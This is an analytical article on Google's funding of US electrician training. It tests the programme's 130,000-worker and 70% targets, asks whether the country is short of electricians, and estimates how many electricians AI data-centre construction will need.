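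etA itself puts more emphasis on access than on AI. It discussed its work with Google in a 32-minute podcast episode, Say Watt Podcast's *Collaboration That Expands Opportunity*, and introduced the subject as a way to expand access to apprenticeships and help more people enter the industry. Indiana offers the clearest evidence of spending for that purpose, because the local NECA chapter tied part of the grant specifically to first-year places.

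## What do the figures 100,000, 30,000 and 70% mean?

Of the 130,000 people in Google's announcement, only 30,000 would be new to the trade. The other 100,000 are working electricians who would "strengthen their skills", as Porat and colleagues write in Google's policy paper. Google estimates that the programme could increase the number of new electricians by 70%, but neither Google nor etA has published the starting number.

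### New electricians and existing ones

Google's blog post listed "100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices" side by side, without explaining that the first group already works in the trade. Cooper's figure of more than 100,000 electricians entering the trade is over three times the number of newcomers in Google's plan, but Electrical Review repeated it. In December 2025, EC&M still described the aim as training "an additional 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices". AIwire (2025) wrote that the money would train 100,000 electricians, which is accurate only if it means people who are already electricians. Reuters was more careful, referring in its opening sentence to "tens of thousands of new" electricians, which fits the 30,000.

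The grant's two targets add up to 130,000, which happens to equal the number of additional electricians that the consultancy McKinsey estimated the United States would need by 2030. The total is easy to misread because the paper by Porat and colleagues cites that estimate shortly before describing the grant, and Porat gave the estimate and the targets in consecutive sentences of her July 2025 speech. The 30,000 apprentices would cover at most 23% of the gap, though a listener could conclude that the programme would close all of it. Google says that no single organisation could do so.

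Upskilling might still help a little with a shortage. If training made 100,000 electricians 5% more productive, the effect would be similar to adding 5,000 workers, but Google has given no such estimate. Going by Porat's speech, these workers get access to AI-powered learning tools, but Google hasn't said how much training a worker needs to count towards the 100,000. An electrician who used the tools for an afternoon might count the same as one who took a long course on high-voltage equipment.

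Google has also become vaguer about the number. When Johnson announced the second grant in June 2026, she wrote that earlier funding was helping etA train "tens of thousands of electrical workers", which is an odd way to describe 100,000 or 130,000 people. It may just be loose wording, since Google hasn't announced a lower target.

The 30,000 figure has a different problem, because an apprentice isn't yet an electrician. About a third of etA's inside apprentices never finish, so 30,000 entrants would produce roughly 20,000 journey-level electricians. Many of those would qualify after 2030, because someone who starts a four-year programme in 2027 finishes in 2031 at the earliest. If Google means that 30,000 people will complete their training by 2030, the target is much harder, and almost all of them would have to start by 2026. The wording "train 30,000 new apprentices" could mean either,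 but starting 30,000 apprentices is the more likely meaning.

### What does the 70% imply?

If Google's 30,000 extra apprentices are a 70% increase, the number expected without the programme is about 43,000 (30,000 ÷ 0.7). Over five years, that is about 8,600 a year, which the programme would raise to about 14,600.

The 70% can't sensibly refer to all 130,000 people, because the baseline would then be about 186,000 over five years, or 37,000 a year. By the IBEW's count, the union programmes together had only 52,000 apprentices in January 2025.

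The paper contains one other number that could serve as a baseline. Porat and colleagues say that about 7,000 people become electricians each year, while nearly 10,000 retire or change careers. At that rate, 35,000 people would enter the trade over five years. An extra 30,000 would be an 86% increase, while a 70% increase would be only 24,500. The 7,000 figure is doubtful, but even if it were right, Google must have used a different baseline to get 70% or rounded very loosely.

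Union graduates are a plausible baseline for the 70%. If the union system stays at 52,000 apprentices, each programme lasts five years, and a third of every intake leaves at an even rate over that time, about 12,500 people would start each year and 8,300 would finish. The 8,300 is close to the 8,600 implied by Google's percentage, though that could be a coincidence. If graduates are the baseline, 70% is too high, because Google would be comparing people who start an apprenticeship with people who complete one. If it counted only the 20,000 or so apprentices likely to finish, the increase would be about 47%.

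For five states, Google or its partners have published both a number of apprentices and a percentage, so the same division works there.

| Area | Apprentices by 2030 | Stated increase | Implied baseline | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina | More than 160 | Nearly 150% | About 110 | Who's On The Move |
| Iowa | More than 700 | 95% | About 740 | Corridor Business Journal |
| Indiana | 524 | 42% | About 1,250 | The Electrical Distributor |
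| Texas | More than 1,700 | Nearly 110% | About 1,550 | Google |
| Virginia | 2,741 | About 135% | About 2,030 | Google |
| United States | 30,000 | 70% | About 43,000 | Porat and colleagues |

These baselines are too small to include every new electrician in a state. Texas has more than four times as many people as Indiana, but its implied baseline is only about a quarter larger. Most likely, Google counts only union apprentices, or only those at the centres it funds, and non-union programmes train a larger share of electricians in some states than in others. A small baseline also makes a large percentage easy to reach. South Carolina's percentage is the highest in the table, but it amounts to around 160 people, or some 30 a year.

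Iowa is the only place where anyone has explained what the percentage measures. Jebediah Novak, the training director at the Cedar Rapids Electrical Trade Center, told Corridor Business Journal that the 95% was an increase in the number of registered electrical apprentices in the state. Google (2025) called it an increase in the "electrical workforce pipeline". A press release quoted in part by The Gazette's *Google announces $7B investment in Iowa to expand cloud, AI infrastructure* (2025) referred to the projected pipeline of new electrical workers. Registered apprentices are everyone in training at a given moment, while a projected pipeline of new workers is a forecast of how many will arrive over several years.

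Novak's definition doesn't fit the national figure very well either. Another 30,000 apprentices would be a 58% increase on the 52,000 union apprentices in January 2025, and a smaller increase on the 59,000 that IEC reported for 2025. Google may have used an older or narrower count.

Porat said the expanded grant would increase Pennsylvania's projected pipeline by 64%, but the percentage comes without any numbers, so the increase could be a hundred apprentices or several thousand.

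The targets for Indiana and Virginia are for training capacity, so the percentages for those states are also correct only if contractors fill every new place. If contractors hired only half of the 2,741 additional apprentices in Virginia, the increase there would be about 68% instead of 135%.

The deadline is also slightly unclear. In April 2025 Google gave itself five years, which matches the "by 2030" in the policy paper. Google repeated the 70% figure in a later post, *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, and again wrote "within the next five years". Taken literally, that would make the deadline later, but Google probably just reused the sentence.

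### How much money is there for each person?

The amount per person depends on which grant and which group of people one uses.

| Money | People | Amount each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First grant as first reported, $10 million | 130,000 workers and apprentices | $77 |
| First grant by the IBEW's count, $15.75 million | 130,000 workers and apprentices | $121 |
| First grant by the IBEW's count, $15.75 million | 30,000 new apprentices only | $525 |
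| Local half of the first grant, $7.5 million | 30,000 new apprentices only | $250 |
| All trades funding announced in June 2026, $50 million | 300,000 workers | $167 |

The last row drew public criticism. TechRadar's *Google is spending $50 million on 'growing the next generation'* argued that about $166 a worker was unlikely to achieve much. The amount per worker could be even lower, because Google promised to reach "more than" 300,000 people. TechRadar calculated that Google's revenue was $50.9 million an hour in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than the entire $50 million commitment. Google earns $50 million in operating profit in under three hours. It also planned to spend $180–190 billion on AI-related investment that year, roughly 3,700 times the commitment.

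The criticism is right that these sums can't train an electrician. Even $525 is less than a third of what the St. Louis training centre spends on one trainee in a year, and a full apprenticeship costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly in wages. But TechRadar treats all 300,000 people as additions to the workforce. Many may only take a short course such as AI Essentials, for which $167 each could be plenty. A low cost per head is therefore quite believable for most people in Google's totals, mainly because most of them won't receive much training.

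For new apprentices, the reply to the critics is that Google doesn't have to pay for the whole apprenticeship. Contractors pay the wages and most of the cost of classes, which is also why, as the IBEW points out, apprentices finish with almost no debt. The grant only has to cover the cost of adding places to a system that others keep running.

Adding apprentices can be quite cheap. The Indiana grant comes to $763 per additional apprentice and the Iowa grant to $714. At the instructor salaries CSIS gives, Indiana's $400,000 would pay six or seven instructors for a year. Six instructors could make a real difference to three training centres that had classrooms but nobody to teach, but only if employers were hiring.

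But even these rates are too high for the first grant to reach the national target. At about $740 an apprentice, the $7.5 million that etA set aside for local centres would pay for around 10,000 of the 30,000 places. Paying for all of them would take about $22 million. The remaining places would have to come from the second grant, from cheaper expansion elsewhere, or from growth that the centres pay for themselves. Google could reasonably count that self-funded growth if its money had made the growth possible, but much less so if the centres were expanding anyway.

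### How many would have trained anyway?

The reply about employers doesn't settle whether the 30,000 apprentices would come on top of the usual intake, which matters more than the amount per head. The system takes in about 12,500 people a year, so 30,000 new apprentices would start within two and a half years without Google's help. The target only means something if the 30,000 are extra. Google probably intends this, since the 70% describes an increase and the national announcement says that etA will boost the number of apprentices. But the announcement doesn't say that all 30,000 are extra, only that they are "new", which is true of every first-year apprentice.

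The state announcements differ on whether their figures count only additional apprentices. The Electrical Distributor reported "an additional 524 apprentices" for Indiana, and Google also used "additional" for Virginia. For Texas, Google said etA would boost the number of apprentices but described the 1,700 only as apprentices the initiative would train, so some of them might have joined anyway.

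Suppose only one in ten of the 30,000 apprentices owed their place to the first grant. Google would then have paid $5,250 for each of those 3,000 people, which is small compared with the cost of an apprenticeship, so the grant might well be worthwhile. But the programme would have raised the number of new apprentices by about 7% over the implied baseline, rather than the 70% Google promised. The low cost per head is therefore weak evidence that the programme will reach its target.

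To find out, someone would need each centre's forecast of its apprentice intake from before Google's money arrived. Google or etA must have had some such forecast to calculate the percentages, and publishing it would let outsiders compare it with the actual intake. Even then, if construction grew faster than the forecast assumed, a centre could exceed it whether or not the grant had helped. Comparing centres that received direct grants with similar ones that didn't would be more informative, but still imperfect, because Google chose places where it expects high demand for electricians.

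## Is the United States short of electricians?

Google justifies its grants by pointing to a shortage of electricians. Economists usually say there is a shortage when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it, so vacancies stay open. Employers often use the word more loosely, for any trouble hiring at the pay they planned to offer. If there were a shortage in the economists' sense, firms would bid against each other, and electricians' pay would rise faster than other workers'. Vacancies would also stay open longer, projects would run late, and firms would pay more for overtime and travel.

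By these signs, experienced electricians are probably scarce on some large projects, but the national figures don't show a general shortage. Several numbers that people quote as proof of a shortage, including two in Google's policy paper, measure something else or are out of date.

### What the official figures measure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that electricians held about 821,000 jobs in 2025 and expects 896,900 by 2035. That is growth of 9%, while the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 3.5% for all jobs. The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, 24% more than the median for all workers and 9% more than the median for construction trades.

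The bureau also projects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year. Most of these come from people leaving the occupation. The number of jobs should grow by 75,900 over ten years, or about 7,600 a year, so roughly nine openings in ten replace someone. The bureau's page on electricians doesn't split the replacements by cause, but Metal Construction News gives its rates for all construction trades: each year 3.1% of workers leave the labour force and 4.7% move to an unrelated occupation. If electricians leave in the same proportions, the openings break down roughly like this:

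| Reason for the opening | Average per year |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in the number of jobs | 7,600 |
| Electricians who retire or otherwise stop working | About 26,000 |
| Electricians who change occupation | About 39,000 |
| All openings | 72,700 |

An electrician who moves to another contractor doesn't create an opening in this count, but one who becomes a construction manager does.

A high number of openings isn't evidence of a shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* defines openings as positions that employers create and fill over a year, and states that the bureau doesn't project labour supply. The bureau's older *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its projections assume a labour market in balance, apart from some normal unemployment between jobs. The projections therefore can't reveal a shortage. The number of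 openings also doesn't show how many people the country needs to train, because some people who fill them already have the skills.

People in the industry often misread the figure. IEC's *Workforce Development Issue Brief* (2026) told policymakers that America needs 80,000 "net new" electricians each year. That would nearly double the trade in a decade. Two months earlier, IEC had put the growth at about 7,000 jobs a year. The manufacturer 3M describes a similar number, 81,000, as "unfilled" positions, and The Electrical Worker called them new jobs.

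The official forecast has also changed little during the AI boom. The bureau projected 73,500 openings a year for the decade to 2032, later raised the figure to about 81,000, and has now cut it to 72,700. Older forecasts are much lower, but only because the bureau used a different method. When Jarvis (2015) testified to Congress for NECA, the official forecast was about 224,000 openings over a decade, or 22,400 a year. The bureau has since found that the old method missed many people who change careers, and it warns against comparing the two series.

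The current projection partly accounts for AI. The bureau expects data centres to increase demand for electricity, and the resulting grid upgrades to create work for electricians. But the projection will be too low if data centre construction grows faster than the bureau assumed.

### Do 10,000 electricians leave each year while only 7,000 join?

Porat and colleagues write in Google's policy paper that nearly 10,000 electricians leave the trade each year and about 7,000 join. If those figures are right, the number of electricians is falling by about 3,000 a year.

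The nearest footnote cites CNBC's *America's demand for skilled electricians is entering a boom cycle* (2024), which gives the same two numbers without a source. CNBC was careless with at least one other statistic, reporting that electrician employment would grow by 6% a year until 2032 when the official projection was 6% over the whole decade.

The claim is much older than the CNBC article. Electrical Wholesaling's *Battle of the Ages* (November 2017) credited NECA with the claim that 7,000 electricians join the industry each year and 10,000 retire. PayScale's *Shortage of Electricians Leads to Shockingly High Salary Potential and Opportunities* also credited NECA, in about 2019. By about 2021, IEC was attributing the numbers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics and had changed "retire" to "leave". CNBC then wrote "retire or change careers", which IBEW Local 3 in New York repeated. When Google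 used the claim in 2025, it was at least seven years old, and the 10,000 figure hadn't changed even though it now covered more than retirements.

The claim that only 10,000 electricians leave each year is wrong for the trade as a whole. At that rate, with 821,000 electricians, the average one would stay in the trade for about 80 years. The official projections imply that about 65,000 leave each year. Even counting only retirements, a typical career of 40 years would mean about 20,000 a year.

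Google's figure for new entrants is even less accurate. IEC counts 46,921 new electrician apprentices in 2024 and estimates 49,150 for 2025, about seven times Google's figure. Some people also enter the trade without a registered apprenticeship. Even if a third of apprentices drop out, as in the union programme, over 30,000 of the 2025 intake would finish.

Employment figures support the same conclusion. The country had about 54,000 more electricians in 2024 than in 2019, whereas a loss of 3,000 a year would have left it with 15,000 fewer. The employment data come from the official wage survey, as reproduced by IEC, and exclude the self-employed.

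The claim might once have described the union part of the trade. If 7,000 people started a five-year apprenticeship each year and nobody dropped out, there would be 35,000 apprentices at any time, which is close to the IBEW's total of about 36,000 inside apprentices in 2020, according to The Electrical Worker. IEC's figures imply that there were about 233,000 union electricians in 2025, and 10,000 of them could plausibly leave in a year.

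But NECA's other statements from the time don't quite match. In September 2017 it said its members needed 15,000 additional workers a year, half of them to replace retirees (Swedberg 2017, *Help Wanted*). That would be 7,500 retirements rather than 10,000. In a 2023 paper for Congress, NECA put the need at over 12,000 workers a year for "attrition and growth". Both figures are about the right size for the union sector and far too small for the whole country, so the claim is most likely based on a union-only figure.

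Even for the union sector, the claim is now out of date. The IBEW had 52,000 apprentices by January 2025, and the IEC estimates that about 16,700 people started union apprenticeships that year. At the usual dropout rate, about 11,000 of them will finish, more than the 10,000 who leave according to the claim. The union's construction membership also rose by more than 17,000 in a year, to nearly 460,000.

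### What does the estimate of 130,000 more electricians cover?

Porat and colleagues say the United States will need 130,000 extra electricians by 2030 to build data centres and manufacturing plants, a figure they attribute to a July 2023 McKinsey report on generative AI and American jobs.

The estimate measures extra demand rather than vacancies, and as Google presents it, it doesn't subtract the people who will qualify by 2030 anyway. Spread over the seven years from 2023, it comes to about 18,600 electricians a year. The wage survey figures show an increase of about 27,000 in 2024 alone, so the trade can grow that quickly. But many of the new electricians work on houses, offices and repairs, and some were apprentices, so builders of data centres and factories may still lack the people they want.

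McKinsey's estimate is hard to reconcile with the official one. The bureau expects 75,900 more jobs by 2035 across all electrical work, while McKinsey expected a need for 130,000 more electricians by 2030 for only two kinds of building. The bureau's estimate may be too low, or McKinsey's too high. Both could also be roughly right if construction peaks around 2030 and many of the jobs are gone by 2035.

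The estimate also predates much of the AI building boom, and people have started to use a larger one. In March, Fortune (2026) reported projections that AI-driven demand would require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade, and that about 20,000 would retire each year. These numbers probably come from a Microsoft opinion article in Fox Business, *The country needs more electricity — and more electricians*, which put the total number of recruits needed at "probably half a million" and called this a best guess. It assumed 20,000 retirements a year, or 200,000 over the decade, which leaves 300,000. Both articles say that nearly 30% of union electricians are aged 50 to 70.

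The newer figure is therefore not obviously better than McKinsey's. The retirement assumption is reasonable, since it matches a 40-year career. But the other 300,000 is about four times the growth the bureau projects, and Microsoft builds data centres, so it has an interest in governments paying attention to the problem.

The Swedish business site Dagens PS still used the old figure in an August 2026 headline, *130 000 elektriker saknas när AI-hallarna ska byggas* ("130,000 electricians are missing when the AI halls are to be built"; Jacobs, 2026). The figure was a forecast of extra demand, but the headline reports it as a shortfall.

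### Pay and vacancies in 2025 and 2026

Pay is the best available test of a shortage, and national pay data don't show one. Electricians' median pay rose by about 1.3%, from $62,350 in May 2024 to $63,190 in May 2025. The median for all workers rose by 3.0%, from $49,500 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment by major occupational group*) to $50,980. Electricians' lead over the typical worker therefore shrank from 26% to 24%, whereas a general shortage should have widened it.

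A single year's change in median pay is limited evidence of a shortage. The bureau didn't design its wage survey to track changes from one year to the next. Federal statistics also count apprentices as electricians, and apprentices now make up about one in six, so a large intake of trainees can lower the median even if every experienced electrician gets a raise. The survey leaves out overtime and probably misses most travel allowances, and firms in a hurry are likely to spend extra on both. It doesn't yet cover pay in 2026.

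There is some evidence that this extra money matters. *The Electrical Worker* reported in January 2025 that electricians who can travel use online tools to compare jobs' pay above the union rate and daily allowances. *US Craft Labor Outlook*, from the market-data company Industrial Info Resources, described wages and daily allowances as "still climbing" across American construction in 2026. The company sells data to the industry and its description covers all the construction trades, so this is fairly weak evidence about electricians. Still, it fits a market where the usual rate moves slowly and firms add money on the jobs that are hardest to staff.

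Official vacancy data can't show whether the United States is short of electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counted 6.9 million unfilled jobs across the economy in January 2026, but it breaks the figures down by industry, region and size of employer, not by trade. No official figures show how many electrician jobs are vacant or how long they stay open.

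Dan Peyovich, who runs the contractor Dycom Industries, told a conference in June 2026 that there was "no doubt" about a skilled trade shortage (Fortune, 2026). In October, *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) reported that employers were turning to schools, apprenticeships and staffing firms as data centre construction made hiring harder. These employers' accounts are probably honest, but they don't show what pay was offered for the unfilled jobs.

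Demand has grown unevenly across the country. IEC estimates that electrician employment grew by 56% in Tennessee, 54% in Arizona, 50% in Arkansas and 32% in Virginia between 2019 and 2025, compared with 9% nationally. It fell by 25% in the state with the steepest decline. Shortages are most likely in the fast-growing states, which include Virginia, the state with the most data centres. But growth of 50% in six years also means that employers there found a lot of electricians.

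Average pay in 2024 was highest in Alaska ($92,508), Oregon ($88,537) and North Dakota ($84,483), according to the statistics site Data USA. None of the three is among the states where employment grew fastest. Living costs, union membership and remoteness probably explain more of the gap in pay levels between states than AI does, and comparing pay growth by state would be more useful.

A single project can also need more electricians than the local area has. The head of the local IBEW branch told CNBC that Micron's planned chip factories near Syracuse, New York, will need 2,500 electricians. A state's average pay wouldn't reveal much about a local shortage like that, particularly if many of the workers travelled from elsewhere.

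### Would higher pay or more training fill the jobs?

The unions describe the situation in the strongest terms. Aaron Jones, who markets the IBEW and NECA's joint recruitment campaign, told The Electrical Worker, "There isn't a shortage; there is a vacuum." He said some projects need more electricians than their state has. Since its relaunch in 2021, the campaign, We Power America, had received 250,000 applications for work in places where contractors' requests for electricians had gone unfilled.

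The applications suggest that many people want these jobs. Some may have lacked the right skills or been unwilling to travel, but the union's rules had also kept experienced people waiting. In late 2024, the IBEW and NECA agreed that a non-union electrician with at least 12,000 hours of experience could go straight onto the first-priority hiring list in their home area, if the local union's business manager approved. An official responsible for organising said there was no justifiable reason to make such people wait when a job was open.

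Contractors argue that recruiting beginners doesn't quickly fix a shortage, because apprentices need supervision. According to IEC's *When Hiring Isn't Enough* (2026), a firm loses both a worker and a teacher when an experienced electrician retires. On this view, the country could have plenty of applicants and apprentices and still be short of journey-level electricians.

The age of the workforce adds to concerns about a shortage. NECA said in 2023 that the average journeyman was about 53 and that nearly 70% of supervisors were Baby Boomers. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that older workers are less likely to change careers, so an older workforce doesn't necessarily lose more people overall. Construction trades lose about 7.7% of their workers a year, compared with 10.6% for all occupations.

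Economists usually respond to reports of a shortage by saying that employers might fill their vacancies if they paid more. Pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give this some support. In 2025, the median electrician earned $61,570 at an electrical contractor, $74,550 in manufacturing and $79,820 in government. Contractors employ about two-thirds of electricians and make most of the complaints about shortages, yet manufacturers pay 21% more. Part of the gap exists because contractors employ most of the apprentices, who earn less, but contractors probably still have room to raise pay to keep experienced electricians.

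Higher pay at one firm mostly draws electricians from other firms, which then have vacancies to fill. CNBC put average pay at $82,664 for IBEW electricians and $56,180 for non-union ones, so many non-union electricians have a strong reason to switch. The IBEW expects its contractors to pursue the largest projects, which pay the highest premiums, and to leave maintenance, housing and small commercial jobs to non-union firms. Homeowners may therefore wait longer for an electrician even when data centres can find enough.

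Pay would have to rise across the whole trade to increase the national supply of electricians. Higher pay would probably have its quickest effect by persuading electricians to stay. If about 39,000 a year move to other occupations, keeping one in ten of them would add 3,900 electricians a year. Google's target would likely produce about 20,000 electricians, or about 4,000 a year over five years. The 39,000 include apprentices who quit, but many of the others are already trained. Retention is a problem across the trades. *A very leaky pipeline* (Rogelberg, October 2026) covered a report that attributed hiring difficulties to an ageing workforce and to young workers who don't stay.

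More training places would also help where contractors have work for apprentices, and queues at some large training centres suggest that people would fill them at today's apprentice wages. That is the best argument for Google's approach, but training takes years, while higher pay can bring an electrician to a site within weeks.

The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different time spans. Pay in this trade adjusts slowly because union agreements set wages years ahead and contractors often agree a price with the customer before they hire. If demand keeps rising faster than pay, vacancies can last for several years, even though higher wages would eventually fill them. Economists call this a dynamic shortage, and it probably best describes what large projects face now. It would also explain why firms have been adding travel money while national median pay has barely moved.

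Contractors have reason to be cautious about training for a boom. In 2000, NECA's magazine, Electrical Contractor, ran an article called "Electrician Shortage: It's Too Late to Avoid It." Within ten years, the Great Recession had forced tens of thousands of experienced workers out of construction and cut apprentice recruitment to record lows. People who start an apprenticeship now will need the work to last beyond 2030.

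## How many electricians do AI data centres need, and for how long?

In the highest of CSIS's three scenarios, building AI data centres would keep about 9,000 electricians, roughly 1% of the trade, busy full time until 2030. The newest forecasts of data centre growth imply more, probably 13,000 to 21,000. The country has enough electricians for either number, but a single large site can need more than live nearby. Many of the apprentices Google is helping to train will also qualify only after the sites now under construction have opened.

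### What electricians do on a data centre

A large data centre often has its own substation. From there, electricians run cables to the switchgear (cabinets of breakers and switches that can cut off part of the system) and on to smaller transformers near the server halls. They connect the diesel or gas generators that take over in a power cut, and the batteries that carry the load until the generators start. Inside the halls, they bring power to each rack, or cabinet of computers. They also wire the cooling pumps, alarms and sensors. Finally, they help test the whole system, including by cutting the mains to check whether the backup works.

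AI makes each of these jobs bigger. According to CSIS, an AI rack draws 40–50 kilowatts, compared with 5–10 in a conventional data centre. An AI rack is the size of a wardrobe and uses about as much power as 30 or 40 average American homes. It needs heavier cables and usually liquid cooling, which adds pumps and controls to wire. A fault can destroy millions of dollars' worth of computers, so only fully trained electricians work on live equipment.

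Backup systems add many hours of electrical work. A data centre that must never stop often has two separate electrical routes to each rack, either of which can carry the full load, so electricians install nearly twice as much equipment for the same computing. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres use only about half of the grid connection they reserve, mainly because of this redundancy and maintenance. CSIS puts the electrical work for a data centre at about 1,800 hours per megawatt, compared with 200–400 for an ordinary office building.

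### How much will companies build?

In their 2025 paper for Google, Porat and colleagues gave a range of 15 to 90 gigawatts (GW) of new US data centre demand by 2030. New York City's peak demand is about 10 GW. The main forecasts from 2026 are in the upper part of that range or above it.

Smith and colleagues start from expected shipments of computer equipment and calculate how much electricity it will use. In their central case, data centres consume 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, up from 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7%, in 2024. The 2030 total ranges from 521 terawatt-hours with all their lowest assumptions to 843 with all their highest. Consuming 649 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Because data centres use about half the grid capacity they reserve, they would need 148 GW of connections.

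The research firm BloombergNEF instead tracks individual projects and counts those it considers likely to go ahead. Utility Dive reported that the firm now expects 118 GW in 2030, 52% more than it forecast in December. BloombergNEF's alternative forecast, based on deliveries of AI chips, is 42 GW higher. S&P Global (2026) reported that a third group, its subsidiary 451 Research, raised its 2030 forecast from 117 to 183 GW in less than a year.

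| Forecast | Recent level | 2030 | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility Dive, for BloombergNEF | 47 GW (2025) | 118 GW | Data centre capacity |
| Smith and colleagues | 44 GW (2024) | 148 GW | Grid connections, assuming half is used |
| S&P Global, for 451 Research | 64 GW (2025) | 183 GW | Grid power, including cryptocurrency mines |

The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things, and partly because nobody knows how many planned projects companies will finish. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives scenarios for data centres' share of US electricity in 2030, based on how many projects are completed. The low scenario, 9%, includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario, 13%, includes all projects under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced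 planning and a tenth of those in early planning. The high scenario is 17%.

The number of electricians needed depends much more on how much data centre capacity companies build than on how heavily they use it. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, AI servers run at higher loads and electricity use rises by 21%, but the buildings and equipment stay the same.

### From megawatts to electricians

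CSIS's model estimates construction labour at about 5 person-years per megawatt of data centre, 6 per megawatt of power plant and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission, where a person-year is about 2,000 hours. The model then divides this labour among ten groups of occupations.

The three scenarios differ in how long the investment lasts. If AI changes the economy as much as electricity did, heavy investment continues through 2030 and the country needs over 140,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth. If AI is more like the personal computer, investment levels off around 2028 and the country needs over 100,000. If it follows the dot-com boom, investment peaks in 2025 and the country needs about 63,000. All three totals include pipefitters, welders, equipment operators and others as well as electricians.

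The lowest scenario is already out of date. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026), cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that US data centre capacity and demand grew by nearly 30% between January and late November 2026.

The highest scenario assumes 50 GW of new capacity by 2030. At 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, 50,000 megawatts would take 90 million hours, or 45,000 person-years. That is equivalent to 9,000 electricians working full time for five years.

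That figure may be too low even for CSIS's own scenario. CSIS first projected 80 GW, then cut it to 50 GW, largely because AI chips run at only about 60% of their capacity. In CSIS's model, lower use slows investment because each unit of useful computing costs more. But electricians still have to wire a data hall for its full load, however busy the chips are. The original 80 GW would require 14,400 electricians at CSIS's rate. The table also applies the same rate to the newer forecasts.

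| Forecast | New capacity per year | Full-time electricians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, high scenario | 10 GW | 9,000 |
| Utility Dive, for BloombergNEF, 2025–2030 | 14.2 GW | 12,800 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2024–2030 | 17.4 GW | 15,700 |
| S&P Global, for 451 Research, 2025–2030 | 23.8 GW | 21,400 |
| Business Standard, for Goldman Sachs, 2028 only | 52 GW | 46,800 |

Goldman Sachs's figure is for capacity that could come online in one year, and it exceeds all the capacity BloombergNEF counted in the United States at the end of 2025, so it is best read as an upper limit. Even so, building that much would occupy nearly 6% of American electricians, mostly in the year or two before the sites opened.

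The figure of 1,800 hours is uncertain because it doesn't come from timesheets at AI data centres. CSIS set the total at 5 person-years per megawatt and took the mix of trades from official data on non-residential building in general. A data centre contains much more electrical work than a typical shop or office, so the true number could be higher. At 3,000 hours per megawatt, the estimate would rise from 9,000 electricians to 15,000.

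Building power plants and transmission lines adds to the demand for electricians. At CSIS's rates, 50 GW of new generation takes 300,000 person-years, more than the 250,000 for the data centres themselves. If electricians did 18% of this work, as they do on data centres, power plants would need almost 11,000 more of them each year. That is a rough guess, because the share varies with the type of plant and some data centres will use existing power stations. Transmission lines add only 2,500 person-years for all trades in CSIS's model.

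Google is creating some of this extra work. It is building a Texas data centre with the developer Intersect, alongside more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas power, according to Patel (2026) in the trade magazine POWER. Goldman Sachs analysts expect that manufacturing, building and operating power equipment will require another 300,000 workers across the country. They see transmission as harder to staff because the work requires more training.

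If the 20,000 or so apprentices likely to finish under Google's target all worked on data centres, they could cover the demand in every row of the table except the last two. But most will do other work, and many will qualify after 2030.

### Why some places run short anyway

At CSIS's rate, a 1 GW data centre needs 1.8 million electrician-hours, or 900 person-years. Spread evenly over two years, that is 450 electricians. But most of the electrical work comes after the building's shell is up, so the peak crew could easily be twice that size or more. BloombergNEF counts over 70 planned US projects of at least 1 GW, a size it considered large only a year earlier.

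Few local unions have that many people to spare. Some IBEW locals face single data centre projects that need two, three or even four times their membership, according to a press report on a union blog post that Parekh quotes in *AI*. The claim is plausible for a gigawatt site in a rural area, though the IBEW has an interest in stressing demand for its members.

The projects are also concentrated in a few regions. At the end of 2025, about 16 of the country's 47 GW were in the territory of the grid operator PJM, which includes Virginia, and Texas had nearly 9 GW, more than BloombergNEF had forecast. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) finds that this concentration is straining local suppliers and raising building costs, even though data centres will make up only 4.5% of American construction in 2030.

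Data centres compete with other builders for skilled workers. In Abilene, Texas, the site of a huge AI campus, local home builder Gene Lantrip told The Texas Tribune that his houses take two months longer to finish than before the data centres came. In Georgia, where Google has just announced a $17 billion campus, contractors reported similar competition in a survey that *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) covers.

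CSIS expects electricians to move over time to where the work is. Developers use money to speed this up. Some skilled tradespeople on data centres earn over $200,000 a year including signing bonuses, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. Relocation works less well when many large projects reach the same stage at once, because it fills jobs at one site by taking workers from another.

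### Training takes longer than building

Someone who began an apprenticeship in 2025 will finish in 2029 or 2030. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to a study by the data firm Sightline Climate reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). An apprentice hired at the start of construction would therefore be in the first or second year of training when the site opens.

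The whole process of developing a data centre, from buying the land to handing over the building, can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A contractor could take on apprentices when a developer buys a site and have them nearly qualified by the end of the job, but few would risk it because so many announced projects never get built.

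Apprentices can do useful work before they qualify. One who started in mid-2025 and worked full time would have 5,000 hours of experience by the end of 2027, before the year Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW to open. By then, the apprentice could install conduit, pull cable and connect equipment under supervision. The 30,000 apprentices would therefore add some labour during the current boom, though each would do less than a journey-level electrician.

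Much of the benefit would come later, so demand in the 2030s matters. BloombergNEF expects capacity to rise from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035, or about 15 GW a year, slightly faster than in the previous five years. If that's right, data centres would need nearly 14,000 electricians a year in the first half of the 2030s, and Google's apprentices would not finish training too late to help.

### Is labour what holds construction up?

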